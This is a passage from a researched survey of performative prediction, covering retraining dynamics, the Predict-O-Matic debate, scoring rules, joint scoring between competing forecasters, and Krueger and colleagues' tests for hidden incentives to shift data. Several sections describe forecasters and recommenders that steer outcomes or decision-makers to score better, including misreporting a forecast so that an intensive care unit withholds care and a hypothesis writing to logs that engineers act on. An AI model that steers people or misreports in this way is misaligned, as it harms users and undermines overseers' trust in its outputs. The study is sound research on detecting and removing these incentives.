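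In the slides for a talk on this work, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2021) compare two values of ε, starting from a watch time of 1. At ε = 0.4, watch time rises to 1.8, then 2.44, and approaches 5. At ε = 0.6, it rises to 2.2, then 3.64, and grows without limit. Retraining causes this unlimited growth, since watch time at ε = 0.6 would settle at 4 if the platform kept a single version that always predicted 1. The predictions still grow if the platform waits for watch time to settle before each retraining, going from 1 to 4, 8.5 and 15.25.

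More generally, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ measure smoothness and curvature as before. This limit is stricter than the one for people without memory. Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants in three groups that learn about new versions at different speeds. At the two weaker levels of influence they tested, waiting for all groups to catch up before retraining reduced the number of retrainings needed for convergence but took more time overall.

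Memory also makes it harder to define an optimal model, because a model's loss depends on what came before it. Brown and colleagues judge each model by its long-run loss, meaning its loss if the provider never replaced it and people fully adapted to it. Izzo, Zou and Ying (2022), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, try to minimize this loss directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the setting resembles reinforcement learning, with the current population as the state and each release as an action. A provider could then plan a series of releases, perhaps using one version to change its users and a later one to benefit from the change. This would restore the far-sighted incentive across releases, but plain retraining involves no such planning.

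A theory that includes memory suits chat assistants better, since users carry over habits and expectations. But the convergence theorem also assumes that the transition map stays the same over time and is insensitive enough to both the model and the past. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check either condition in practice. Convergence also may not be desirable. In their slides, they warn that retraining a recommender can push people towards more extreme and less diverse preferences.

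### Strong influence with no assumed formula

Hardt controls strong feedback by assuming the response is linear. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) allow the response to have any shape, including sudden jumps, but accept a weaker kind of stability. The provider deploys a model drawn at random from a *mixture* of models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a noticeably lower loss than the mixture does on the combined data the mixture produces.

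Their method deploys a model and uses the resulting data to estimate which changes to its parameters would lower its loss. It then rules out the region of parameters on the side of that model where the estimate predicts no improvement, deploys another model from the remaining region, and repeats. Once the region is small enough, it calculates how often to use each deployed model. The estimates treat each model's data as fixed, so the method doesn't favor models for steering that data.

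For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments needed grows roughly as d × log(1/η), where η is the allowed departure from exact stability. With earlier methods, it grew as a power of 1/η. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when η is small compared with 1/d, no method can do much better than d × log(1/η) in the worst case.

A stable mixture can still predict badly. In the earlier example of an event with no stable forecast, everybody attends if the forecast turnout is below half, and nobody attends otherwise. If the organizer forecasts 49% half the time and 50% the other half, everybody comes after the first forecast and nobody after the second, so average turnout is 50%. The mixture's expected squared loss is 0.255, and the best single forecast for the combined data would have a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore almost stable by the definition above, even though each of its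 forecasts is wrong by about 50 percentage points.

The method needs a convex loss and people who respond to each model the same way whenever it appears. A chat assistant meets neither condition, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters and users remember earlier versions. Farina and Perdomo give an example of a non-convex loss for which every mixture stays at least 0.25 away from stability, and they leave users with memory to future work. The number of deployments is also a problem, since they note that a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year, whereas d runs into the billions for a large language model. The method is more realistic for a system with a handful of adjustable weights.

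### When users and the assistant want the same thing

Retraining can also go wrong when nobody would gain from manipulation. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model in which users adapt their behaviour to the AI system, but their prompts don't fully convey what they want. The provider retrains *greedily*, learning from whatever users currently do without trying alternatives to gain information. The paper focuses on the favourable case in which the users and the AI have the same goals.

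The system may settle on an outcome that is worse than the best available equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour). Banihashem and colleagues find that this happens with some probability in every version of their problem. In an invented example, an assistant can either correct an essay or rewrite it, and users would prefer good corrections to rewrites. If its early corrections are poor, users learn to ask for rewrites, and the provider never collects the data it needs to improve its corrections.

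Hardt's theory rules out this trap by assuming that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. That assumption is easy to satisfy in theory, since even an extremely rare video counts, but a platform that almost never shows a video has little chance of learning how good it is. A provider can reduce the problem by giving some users answers that the current version wouldn't choose.

Banihashem and colleagues also find that in some versions of the problem the system deteriorates, converging to an outcome strictly worse than its starting point. This doesn't require a rare coincidence of parameter values. A chat assistant meets the main conditions, since people learn how to phrase their requests and short prompts often leave their intentions unclear. It fits the other assumptions less well, because some providers test alternative answers and providers' interests don't always match those of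 their users. The theoretical model is also too simple to predict how often real products would deteriorate. But it does show that an assistant can get worse over successive versions without any reward for influencing its users. To detect this, a provider would have to keep an early version for comparison, because each new version can still be the best fit to the data produced under the previous one.

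## The forecaster whose predictions come true: the argument over Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, is about a system that a company trains to make accurate forecasts on any subject. People act on its forecasts, so if it forecasts that stocks will rise, investors buy and stocks rise. The characters disagree about where this leads. One worry is that the system will push the world towards whatever is easiest to forecast, however unpleasant. Another is that it works like a prediction market, where traders bet on events and anyone who can cause an unlikely event can profit by betting on it first. Eventually part of the system distorts forecasts to serve its own goals, and training keeps that part because it adds more accuracy than the distortions remove.

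A good track record would not reveal such influence, because a self-fulfilling prophecy scores as well as any other true prediction. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines such a prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a proof that a pollster can always find an election forecast that the result will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. But the result might also confirm other forecasts, even though publishing them would defeat the candidate who would otherwise have won. Forecasts can also make themselves false. In 2014, a projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 may have helped prevent that outcome by prompting an international response.

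The story combines three claims that need separate evidence. A forecaster might drift into a self-fulfilling forecast, it might search for one, or some part of it might gain weight relative to other parts by changing the data.

### Why learning changes the forecast and not the world

In *Partial Agency*, Demski asks how training for accuracy can teach a predictor to fit its forecasts to the world without also teaching it to influence the world to make its forecasts come true. He answers that training scores a predictor on one question at a time.

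In an invented example, a model forecasts how busy a hospital will be on Monday and on Tuesday. If it overstates Monday's figure, the hospital reschedules some operations, which makes Tuesday much easier to forecast. Suppose the overstatement adds 0.05 to Monday's loss and takes 0.5 off Tuesday's. Training on Monday's result weakens whatever in the network produced the overstatement. Training on Tuesday's result strengthens whatever produced Tuesday's good forecast, but it doesn't specifically strengthen whatever produced the overstatement, even though the overstatement made Tuesday easier to forecast.

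Training could still reinforce the manipulation if the same part of the network both manipulated on Monday and made the easy forecast for Tuesday. Demski considers this fragile, because other parts may be just as able to make that forecast. They would share the credit without taking Monday's loss, and the manipulative part may not gain enough to offset its own. As a crude example, if more than ten parts split the credit of 0.5 evenly, the manipulative one gets less than the 0.05 it lost. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it tracks how much an action helps later on.

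Demski had expected selection to favour "full agents", which use every available means to raise their score, because they would outperform the rest. He now tentatively suggests that learning produces partial agents by default, because it depends on repeating similar tasks with feedback on each. He makes an exception for cases where training produces a part of the network that itself plans towards a goal, since other parts may model too little of its strategy to share the credit.

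The essay offers this as rough intuition, and it covers only how one answer influences later questions. A forecast can also change its own outcome. A commenter objected that a model could lower its loss on the current question by changing the recorded answer instead of its own output, and Demski agreed that short-sightedness doesn't rule this out. Whether training favors self-fulfilling forecasts depends on whether it accounts for a forecast's effect on its own outcome.

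### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a retailer publishes a weekly forecast of the chance that a popular toy will sell out. For a forecast p below 80%, the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5p. At 80% or above, shoppers start to panic, and the true chance is 0.475 + 0.5p. Two forecasts, 60% and 95%, are exactly right once people have heard them. Researchers call these *fixed points*.

The retailer scores forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The expected losses depend on which forecast shoppers heard:

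| | Shoppers heard 60% | Shoppers heard 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from forecasting 60% | 0.673 | 0.531 |
| Loss from forecasting 95% | 1.229 | 0.199 |

Plain retraining compares forecasts within one column. If the retailer has been publishing 60%, its data show the toy selling out 60% of the time, so a forecast of 95% scores badly. If it has been publishing 95%, a forecast of 95% scores best. Retraining also corrects small departures from either forecast, halving the remaining gap each time. A first forecast of 50% leads to 55%, then 57.5%, and so on towards 60%, while a first forecast of 85% leads to 90%, then 92.5%, and so on towards 95%.

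An optimizer of future score accounts for the shoppers' response. If it must choose one of the two accurate forecasts, it picks 95%, because the loss is 0.199 instead of 0.673. If it can publish any forecast, it overstates the chance, as the optimal coin model did, and forecasts about 99%. The true chance is then 97%, and the loss falls to 0.148.

A retrained forecaster settles at a fixed point only if that point is stable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are at 10%, 60% and 90%. If retraining starts at 59%, the forecasts fall towards 10%, and if it starts at 61%, they rise towards 90%. The log loss is the same at 10% and 90%, so it would give an optimizer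 restricted to accurate forecasts no basis for choosing between an outcome where a bank run is likely and one where it is unlikely.

### Drifting into a self-fulfilling forecast

A forecaster can end up at a fixed point even if nothing is searching for one. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) disputes some of the story's fears, and the comments on it include two examples of this. In one, Demski describes someone who regularly asks the system what they are going to do, then often does what it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the system learns the regularities, and its next forecasts reinforce them. Demski says the person and the system together carry out an optimization, although the learning algorithm isn't searching for a fixed point.

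In Vanessa Kosoy's example, a system forecasts either A or B, choosing at random according to its current estimate of their probabilities. If it forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it forecasts B, B always happens. The system estimates the probabilities from past outcomes, without accounting for its effect on them. When it forecasts A half the time, A happens only 49.5% of the time, so its estimate for A falls. Kosoy sketches a proof that it ends up forecasting B every time.

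B wins because it is slightly better at making itself true. An observer would see this as a preference for predictable outcomes, although no step in the training rewards the system for having made B happen. But the drift may be far too slow to matter. If each new estimate used only the latest large batch of outcomes, A's share would shrink by 1% per round, falling from 50% to 1% in about 390 rounds. Kosoy's system learns from the whole record instead, so on average A's share halves only when the record has grown about 10³⁰-fold. In practice, the system stays roughly where its early forecasts left it.

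### Searching for one

Maxwell accepts that a forecaster might influence events but doubts that an ordinary one would search for self-fulfilling forecasts. He calls the ordinary forecaster *dualist*. Its model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but the model doesn't identify that machine as the source of the forecast being computed. The forecaster also can't use that forecast as an input, since the computation hasn't finished. Maxwell contrasts it with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued and realizes that publishing this opinion would make investors sell. The analyst then looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argues that ordinary prediction doesn't include this extra search.

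Evan Hubinger replied that machine learning favours simple models. If a model needs to represent itself, he argued, it would be simpler to reuse the forecasting machinery it already has than to store a second description of it. Maxwell answered that training data rarely contain information about the model, and that a model could easily predict its own outputs without recognizing itself as their source. Neither offered experimental evidence, so their exchange does not settle how readily training would produce self-recognition.

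Lukas Finnveden's objection matters more for the deployment-retraining cycle. He argued that if the loss depends on what happens after each forecast, a model that finds fixed points will be right more often, and training will select it. Maxwell replied that he had supervised learning in mind, not reinforcement learning. They traced their disagreement to whether the model learns from a fixed dataset or from live outcomes, but live outcomes alone don't create an incentive to steer. As Finnveden acknowledged, gradient descent calculates each update as if the data stayed constant, so retraining on live outcomes still compares forecasts within one column of the table. By contrast, an algorithm that tries random changes and keeps whichever scores best after release rewards steering.

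*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways steering can arise even when no gradient passes through the forecast's effects. A model may have learned to search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. A developer, or competition between companies, may select among a population of models. A model may also learn only from historical data and then generalize to a setting where it can influence the outcome.

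A search can even begin with a mistaken belief about the forecaster. A commenter called Bunthut won a prize Maxwell had offered for a clear account of how a dualist system could go wrong. Suppose the system has concluded that "the metal box on your desk", which is actually the system itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well the user protects them, which in turn depends on the box's forecast. The system predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since someone who expects to lose digital records will use more paper. It gives that number as its own forecast, the user neglects the records, and the forecast comes true. The system's belief about the box makes it behave as if paperclips were its goal, though they never were.

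In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell added that a system may revise a story about the future until the story is consistent. If the story includes any forecaster that the system takes to be always right, the revisions can end at a fixed point, even if the system is ignorant of itself. He suggested instead asking the system what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast.

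### Competition inside one learner

The claim that parts of a learner could gain weight by changing the data is easiest to study in a Bayesian learner. Such a learner keeps many hypotheses and weights them by how well they have predicted. After each outcome, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add to 1. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight while predicting worse than before, if its rivals get even worse. In *Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction*, Demski compares this to natural selection, which can spread a gene that outcompetes its rivals while making the whole population less fit.

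Suppose a learner has two equally weighted hypotheses, and both correctly give an event a 90% chance. Each has an expected log loss of 0.325. Suppose the first hypothesis can also affect the event, perhaps by writing something in the system's logs that an engineer reads and acts on. It uses this influence to make the event happen half the time, in a pattern it can predict with 80% accuracy. The second hypothesis doesn't capture the pattern, so it can do no better than 50%.

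The first hypothesis's loss rises to 0.500, but the second's rises to 0.693. On average, each forecast now multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 1.21, so after ten forecasts the odds are typically about 7 to 1. The learner's forecasts get worse throughout, because even if it eventually relies entirely on the first hypothesis, its loss will be 0.500 instead of 0.325.

This reverses the usual worry that a forecaster will make the world more predictable. If a hypothesis makes an event easier to predict for everyone, its rivals benefit too, as in the hospital example. To gain weight, it has to create a pattern that its rivals can't predict. It also needs either a way to affect the world that doesn't depend on its current weight, such as the logs, or an already dominant position.

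Traders in prediction markets are a human parallel, since their profit also depends on being less wrong than others. *Real-Life Examples* describes a poll by an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, which showed the musician Kid Rock ahead in Michigan's 2018 Senate race. The price of a bet on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist investigated and suspected that the firm's creators wanted mainly to fool the press and secondarily to move the market, though a statement for the firm denied the second motive. The case shows how a trader could profit from misleading others, but the people involved understood the market and could plan.

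It is much less clear whether anything similar happens in a neural network. Some researchers think of a large network as a collection of competing smaller ones, but gradient descent doesn't keep them separate or update their weights by Bayes' rule. Using side effects to make the world harder to predict is also a complicated policy, and gradient descent might never find it unless some part of the network was already planning ahead.

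### Scoring rules cannot remove the incentive in general

If something does select for future score, the designer might try to change the score so that honest forecasts score best. A *strictly proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the highest expected score only for reporting its true belief, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper once their signs are reversed. Oesterheld and colleagues study what happens when forecasts do affect outcomes.

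They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even though exactly one fixed point exists and the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also show that this is typical. If the response to forecasts varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between the extremes is optimal. A small departure from an honest forecast reduces accuracy in proportion to the square of its size, but changes how predictable the outcome is in direct proportion to its size. Some small departure therefore improves the score unless the effect on predictability is exactly zero.

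For squared error and two possible outcomes, their limit on the dishonesty (the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability) is the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the biased coin example, the influence was 0.2 and the optimal forecast was 83.3%, so the limit is 0.2 × 33.3, or 6.7 points, which is exactly how far the forecast was from the truth.

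When there are two possible outcomes and the designer knows the maximum strength of the influence, a scoring rule from Oesterheld and colleagues can make the dishonesty as small as desired. The rule's stakes grow exponentially across the range of probabilities, which quickly becomes impractical. If each point of the forecast moves the outcome's probability by at most half a point, keeping the error below about 0.7 points requires penalizing a mistake near 67% roughly 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

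Even then, the forecaster prefers some fixed points to others. In the toy example, their exponential rule would favour 95%, or 60% if the designer swapped the roles of selling out and not selling out. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecast that scored best under the quadratic rule was on average 0.1 away from the true probabilities, measured as straight-line distance.

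These results concern a forecaster that maximizes its expected score, which plain retraining doesn't do. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader has little influence on the price.

### Making forecasters compete

Optimizing a forecast can cause severe harm where no fixed point exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A model that optimizes its future score will forecast exactly 70%, because that is the closest it can get to the truth. The unit then withholds the extra care, and the patients face a 90% risk of death.

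The hospital could ask for a separate forecast for each treatment, so that its choice no longer makes the forecasts wrong. But a forecaster can still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under the first action and a 25% chance under the second. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.562. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

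Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much better it did than the average of the others on the same outcome. If both tell the lie above, both score zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 50%, the decision-maker takes the first action. The honest forecaster then has a loss of 0.693 and the liar 0.916, so the honest one scores 0.223 and the liar scores −0.223. Steering toward a more predictable outcome no longer helps, because it improves both forecasters' results equally and the subtraction cancels the gain.

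Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The result needs strong assumptions. All the forecasters must know the true probabilities, and the list of actions must be detailed enough that forecasts can't influence how the decision-maker carries out the chosen action. In the main version, the decision-maker must also commit to whichever action gets the most favourable forecast from any forecaster, even when the others disagree. Hudson acknowledges that this commitment could be hard to keep and offers alternatives, such as averaging two forecasters' reports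 or choosing at random which forecaster to believe. The basic rule strictly rewards honesty only about the chosen action.

He tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which training directly rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum rule, models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models that competed against copies of themselves kept improving on both measures. The method also worked when the competing forecasts differed slightly, and it reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer.

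The joint score works because it uses the same outcome for both forecasters. An A/B test measures each version on a different group of users, so if one group becomes easier to predict or starts giving higher ratings, only that group's version benefits.

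## A game against one's past self, and a simulated news service

Choosing between versions by A/B test could therefore reward influence on later feedback, even when myopic training does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in 2020 on learners far simpler than a chatbot. They trained the learners only on immediate feedback, added an outer loop that copied whichever learners scored best, and checked whether the learners started giving up current performance for more favourable data later. The idea goes back to a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, which argued that meta-learning, where one learning process adjusts another, can create a hidden incentive to change the data.

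### Two tests in which influence has a price

Krueger and colleagues call their tests *unit tests*, after the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. Each test gives the learner an opportunity to improve its future data by performing worse now, and the learner passes if it doesn't take it. The tests are extremely simple because in a complicated environment, a learner might pass only because it was too weak to find the opportunity.

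In the prediction test, the learner forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best forecast is zero for each. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other is exactly zero at the next step. Forecasting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always forecasting zero for both gives an expected loss of 2 per step, while always forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the first and zero for the second gives about 1.25.

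The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now than cooperating, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that cooperates with probability q therefore receives an average of 0.5q − 0.5 per step, which ranges from −0.5 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates. An agent that cooperates fails this test, because a truly myopic agent would defect every time. The advice assistant faced the same kind of choice, where deciding for the user corresponds to cooperating.

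The agent can't see its previous move, and its only parameter sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a move more likely when a higher reward follows it. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 to make the agent myopic. The agent draws each move independently, so the chance that its previous move was cooperative is the same whether it now cooperates or defects. Comparing the rewards for the two moves is therefore fair, and defecting earns 0.5 more on average. In both tests, learners without an outer loop almost always passed.

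### Copying the best learners

For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues mainly used *population-based training*. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to choose training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), while training is still going on. In the version used for the unit tests, it works as follows:

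1. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. After an interval of T training steps, the algorithm scores every learner.
3. It replaces the parameters and settings of the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%.
4. It changes the settings slightly at random, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the score in the second step doesn't have to be what the learners train on. In one experiment they trained translation models in the usual way but selected them by BLEU, a common measure of translation quality that developers usually can't optimize directly. This raised the BLEU score on a test set from 22.30 to 22.65. In the same way, an outer loop can reward something that the inner loop doesn't train for. Population-based training also copies parameters, so it can spread a learned habit directly, while most other tuning methods can affect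 habits only through the settings.

In the unit tests, the score was just the loss or reward on the last step of the interval, so the performance measure was the same as in training. The learners still often failed both tests when the population was large and the interval was short.

Population size matters because selection can only copy agents already in the population. In the game, each agent's starting parameter comes from a normal distribution, and about 2.3% of agents begin by cooperating at least 88% of the time. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The chance of having at least one such agent is 21% with 10 agents and 90% with 100, and a population of 1,000 contains about 23 of them on average.

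Shorter intervals led to more cooperation, even though a longer interval gives an agent more time to benefit from its influence. Between rounds of copying, myopic training pulls every agent back towards defection, and a short interval leaves less time for that. The outer loop might also preserve cooperation partly by copying low learning rates, since a cooperative agent that learns slowly takes longer to drift towards defection.

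### How one step's score includes the past

Population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, when the outer loop scores a single step and so can't be adding up rewards over time. This happens because the reward on that step depends partly on the previous move, and an agent with much the same parameters usually made that move. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time has an expected reward of −0.05 per step, compared with −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Comparing agents therefore favours cooperation, even though defecting would earn any given agent more on the current step.

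Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, until one of them switches to defecting. They leave out the inner loop and let the worst agent copy the best after every step. They describe the first two steps, and the rest of this table applies the same rules:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 |
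| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 3 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 3 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 3 |

From step 7 on, every agent cooperates and earns 0. Defection gives an agent one good score but lowers its next one, and it dies out after spreading to one other agent.

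The starting mix matters, however. If everyone defects and one agent switches to cooperating, it earns −1 on its first step and is immediately replaced. With T = 2, defection loses this protection because the outer loop scores each agent only after its first move has had its effect. By then the lone cooperator earns 0 and the defectors −0.5, so cooperation spreads. An A/B test that looked only at ratings from its final day would likewise score each version after its earlier behavior had affected its users.

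An outer loop can also favour cooperation more directly, by adding up rewards over a longer period. To test this separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. The payoffs probably explain this. An agent that cooperates for T steps instead of defecting loses 0.5T and gains T − 1, because the benefit of its last move arrives after the period ends. The net change in its total reward is −0.5 for one step, 0 for two and +4 for ten.

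### Learning from a mixed log

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation in agents that had no outer loop. These agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much reward each action leads to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0, each estimate was the average of the immediate rewards the agent had received for that action. The agents took a random action 10% of the time so that they kept learning about both actions.

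If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimate would be 0 for defection and −0.5 for cooperation. But in 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. In three of the first five runs the paper shows, it cooperated around 80–90% of the time. The cooperation continued when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they did not prove that it would last forever.

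To get this result, the researchers gave each agent one artificial memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −0.5, and set its first "previous move" to cooperation. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a myopic Q-learner can cooperate, but not that it usually will.

While the agent prefers cooperation, its occasional random defections mostly follow cooperative moves and earn 0.5, so its estimate for defection rises. When this estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, the agent switches to defecting. The first defection earns 0.5 again, but later ones earn −0.5, and the estimate for defection falls until the agent switches back. The agent rarely cooperates during its defecting phases, so its estimate for cooperation still comes mainly from steps that followed another cooperative move. In the cooperating runs, both estimates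 stayed near −0.07, which by the formula above is the average reward of an agent that cooperates 86% of the time.

The same error can occur in a provider's log if the log combines data from several versions. In an invented example, one version cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, and the provider records 100 moves from each. The average rewards are:

| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
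| Version that cooperates 90% of the time | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Version that cooperates 10% of the time | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Both versions combined | −0.18 | −0.32 |

Within each version, defecting scores 0.5 more than cooperating. In the combined log, cooperating seems to score 0.14 more, because nine tenths of the cooperative moves came from the version that had mostly cooperated on previous moves too. The versions have to differ a lot for this reversal to happen. If they cooperated 80% and 20% of the time, defecting would still score 0.14 more in the combined log.

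The advice assistant's log was misleading in this way when it made decisions look better than explanations. A provider could make the same mistake by training a reward model on ratings from several past releases. If one release had made its users easier to please, the reward model might attribute the higher ratings to that release's style of answering. A new version trained on the reward model would then adopt that style, even if its training was myopic and nobody had selected between versions.

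A provider can avoid this error by comparing answers only within one version, if that version treats all its users alike. An assistant that remembers each user's preferences might always decide for some users and always explain to others, which would bring the error back. Asking one user to rate two answers to the same request is safer, because both answers follow the same history.

Research on pricing algorithms supports this remedy. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed two independent Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. They go through cycles of mostly cooperating, although neither has a strategy of rewarding or punishing the other. Each learner estimates the value of cooperating mainly from times when the other also cooperated, and because it rarely tries an action it doesn't currently favour, an error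 in its estimate for that action can last a long time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. They prove that it disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, which is possible if it also receives information about the reward each of the other actions would have produced. In the game against one's past self, that information would show defection earning 0.5 more than cooperation at every step, just as two answers to the same request allow a fair comparison.

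It is less clear whether cooperation of this kind lasts. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study a class of two-player games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They prove that when Q-learners with no memory of past moves keep exploring, only the competitive outcome is stable in the long run. But reaching it can take extremely long, and the time grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. Their proof covers two learners, not one agent playing against its past self, but it shows why we can't tell from even a 50,000-step run whether a pattern is permanent or slowly disappearing.

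A 2021 result by Bell and colleagues helps explain why the agents kept switching instead of settling on cooperation. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes it, when rewards depend directly on an agent's policy, agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to *ratifiable* policies. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if the agent has no reason to deviate from it while following it. Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable, because an agent that always cooperates could earn 0.5 more at any step by defecting. The result doesn't apply exactly, since the game's rewards depend on the agent's last move, not directly on its policy, but the Q-learners behaved as it would suggest.

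### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, rotating through the copies. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop scores it. A learner that cooperates then loses 0.5 reward, while the next learner in that copy receives the extra reward of 1. Cooperating lowers a learner's own score and raises a competitor's, so the outer loop no longer favors copying cooperators.

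In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop. In every run, it also kept Q-learners from cooperating most of the time, because their previous and current moves were no longer paired. The exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. The paper doesn't explain this, but frequent copying in such a small group may make many learners identical, so that the successor that benefits from a cooperative move is often a copy of the learner that made it.

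A provider could similarly choose each user's version at random each day. This would keep dependence from distorting the comparison, just as choosing each answer at random would have done for the advice assistant's log. But the method also hides effects that a provider would want to reward. If one version taught people to write clearer requests, the other version would benefit just as much, so the teaching would not show up as a difference between them. A tool that changes its manner every day would also annoy people who rely on it.

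### A simulated news service

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive, but their environments contain almost nothing besides that incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore also simulated a news service, in which a recommender learns a real prediction task while it changes its audience.

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and the recommender sees the user's type and puts one kind of article in the top position. The user then clicks on an article according to their type's interests. The recommender is a small neural network that trains to predict these clicks. Its choice of top article changes the audience in two ways:

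- Users of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. This is *covariate shift*, a change in which inputs the model receives.
- Their interest in that kind of article rises slightly, at the expense of their other interests. This is *concept shift*, a change in how the same input relates to the outcome. Krueger and colleagues based it on evidence that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

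Small changes in loyalty can change the audience a lot. Each type has a loyalty score, and its share of visits is proportional to the exponential of that score. When all ten types are equally loyal, each accounts for 10% of visits. If one type's score rises by 1, its share becomes 23%, and if it rises by 3, its share becomes 69%. Each visit can raise the score by at most 0.03, but a type that visits more often has more chances to raise its score. In the simulation, a single type usually took over after a few hundred steps.

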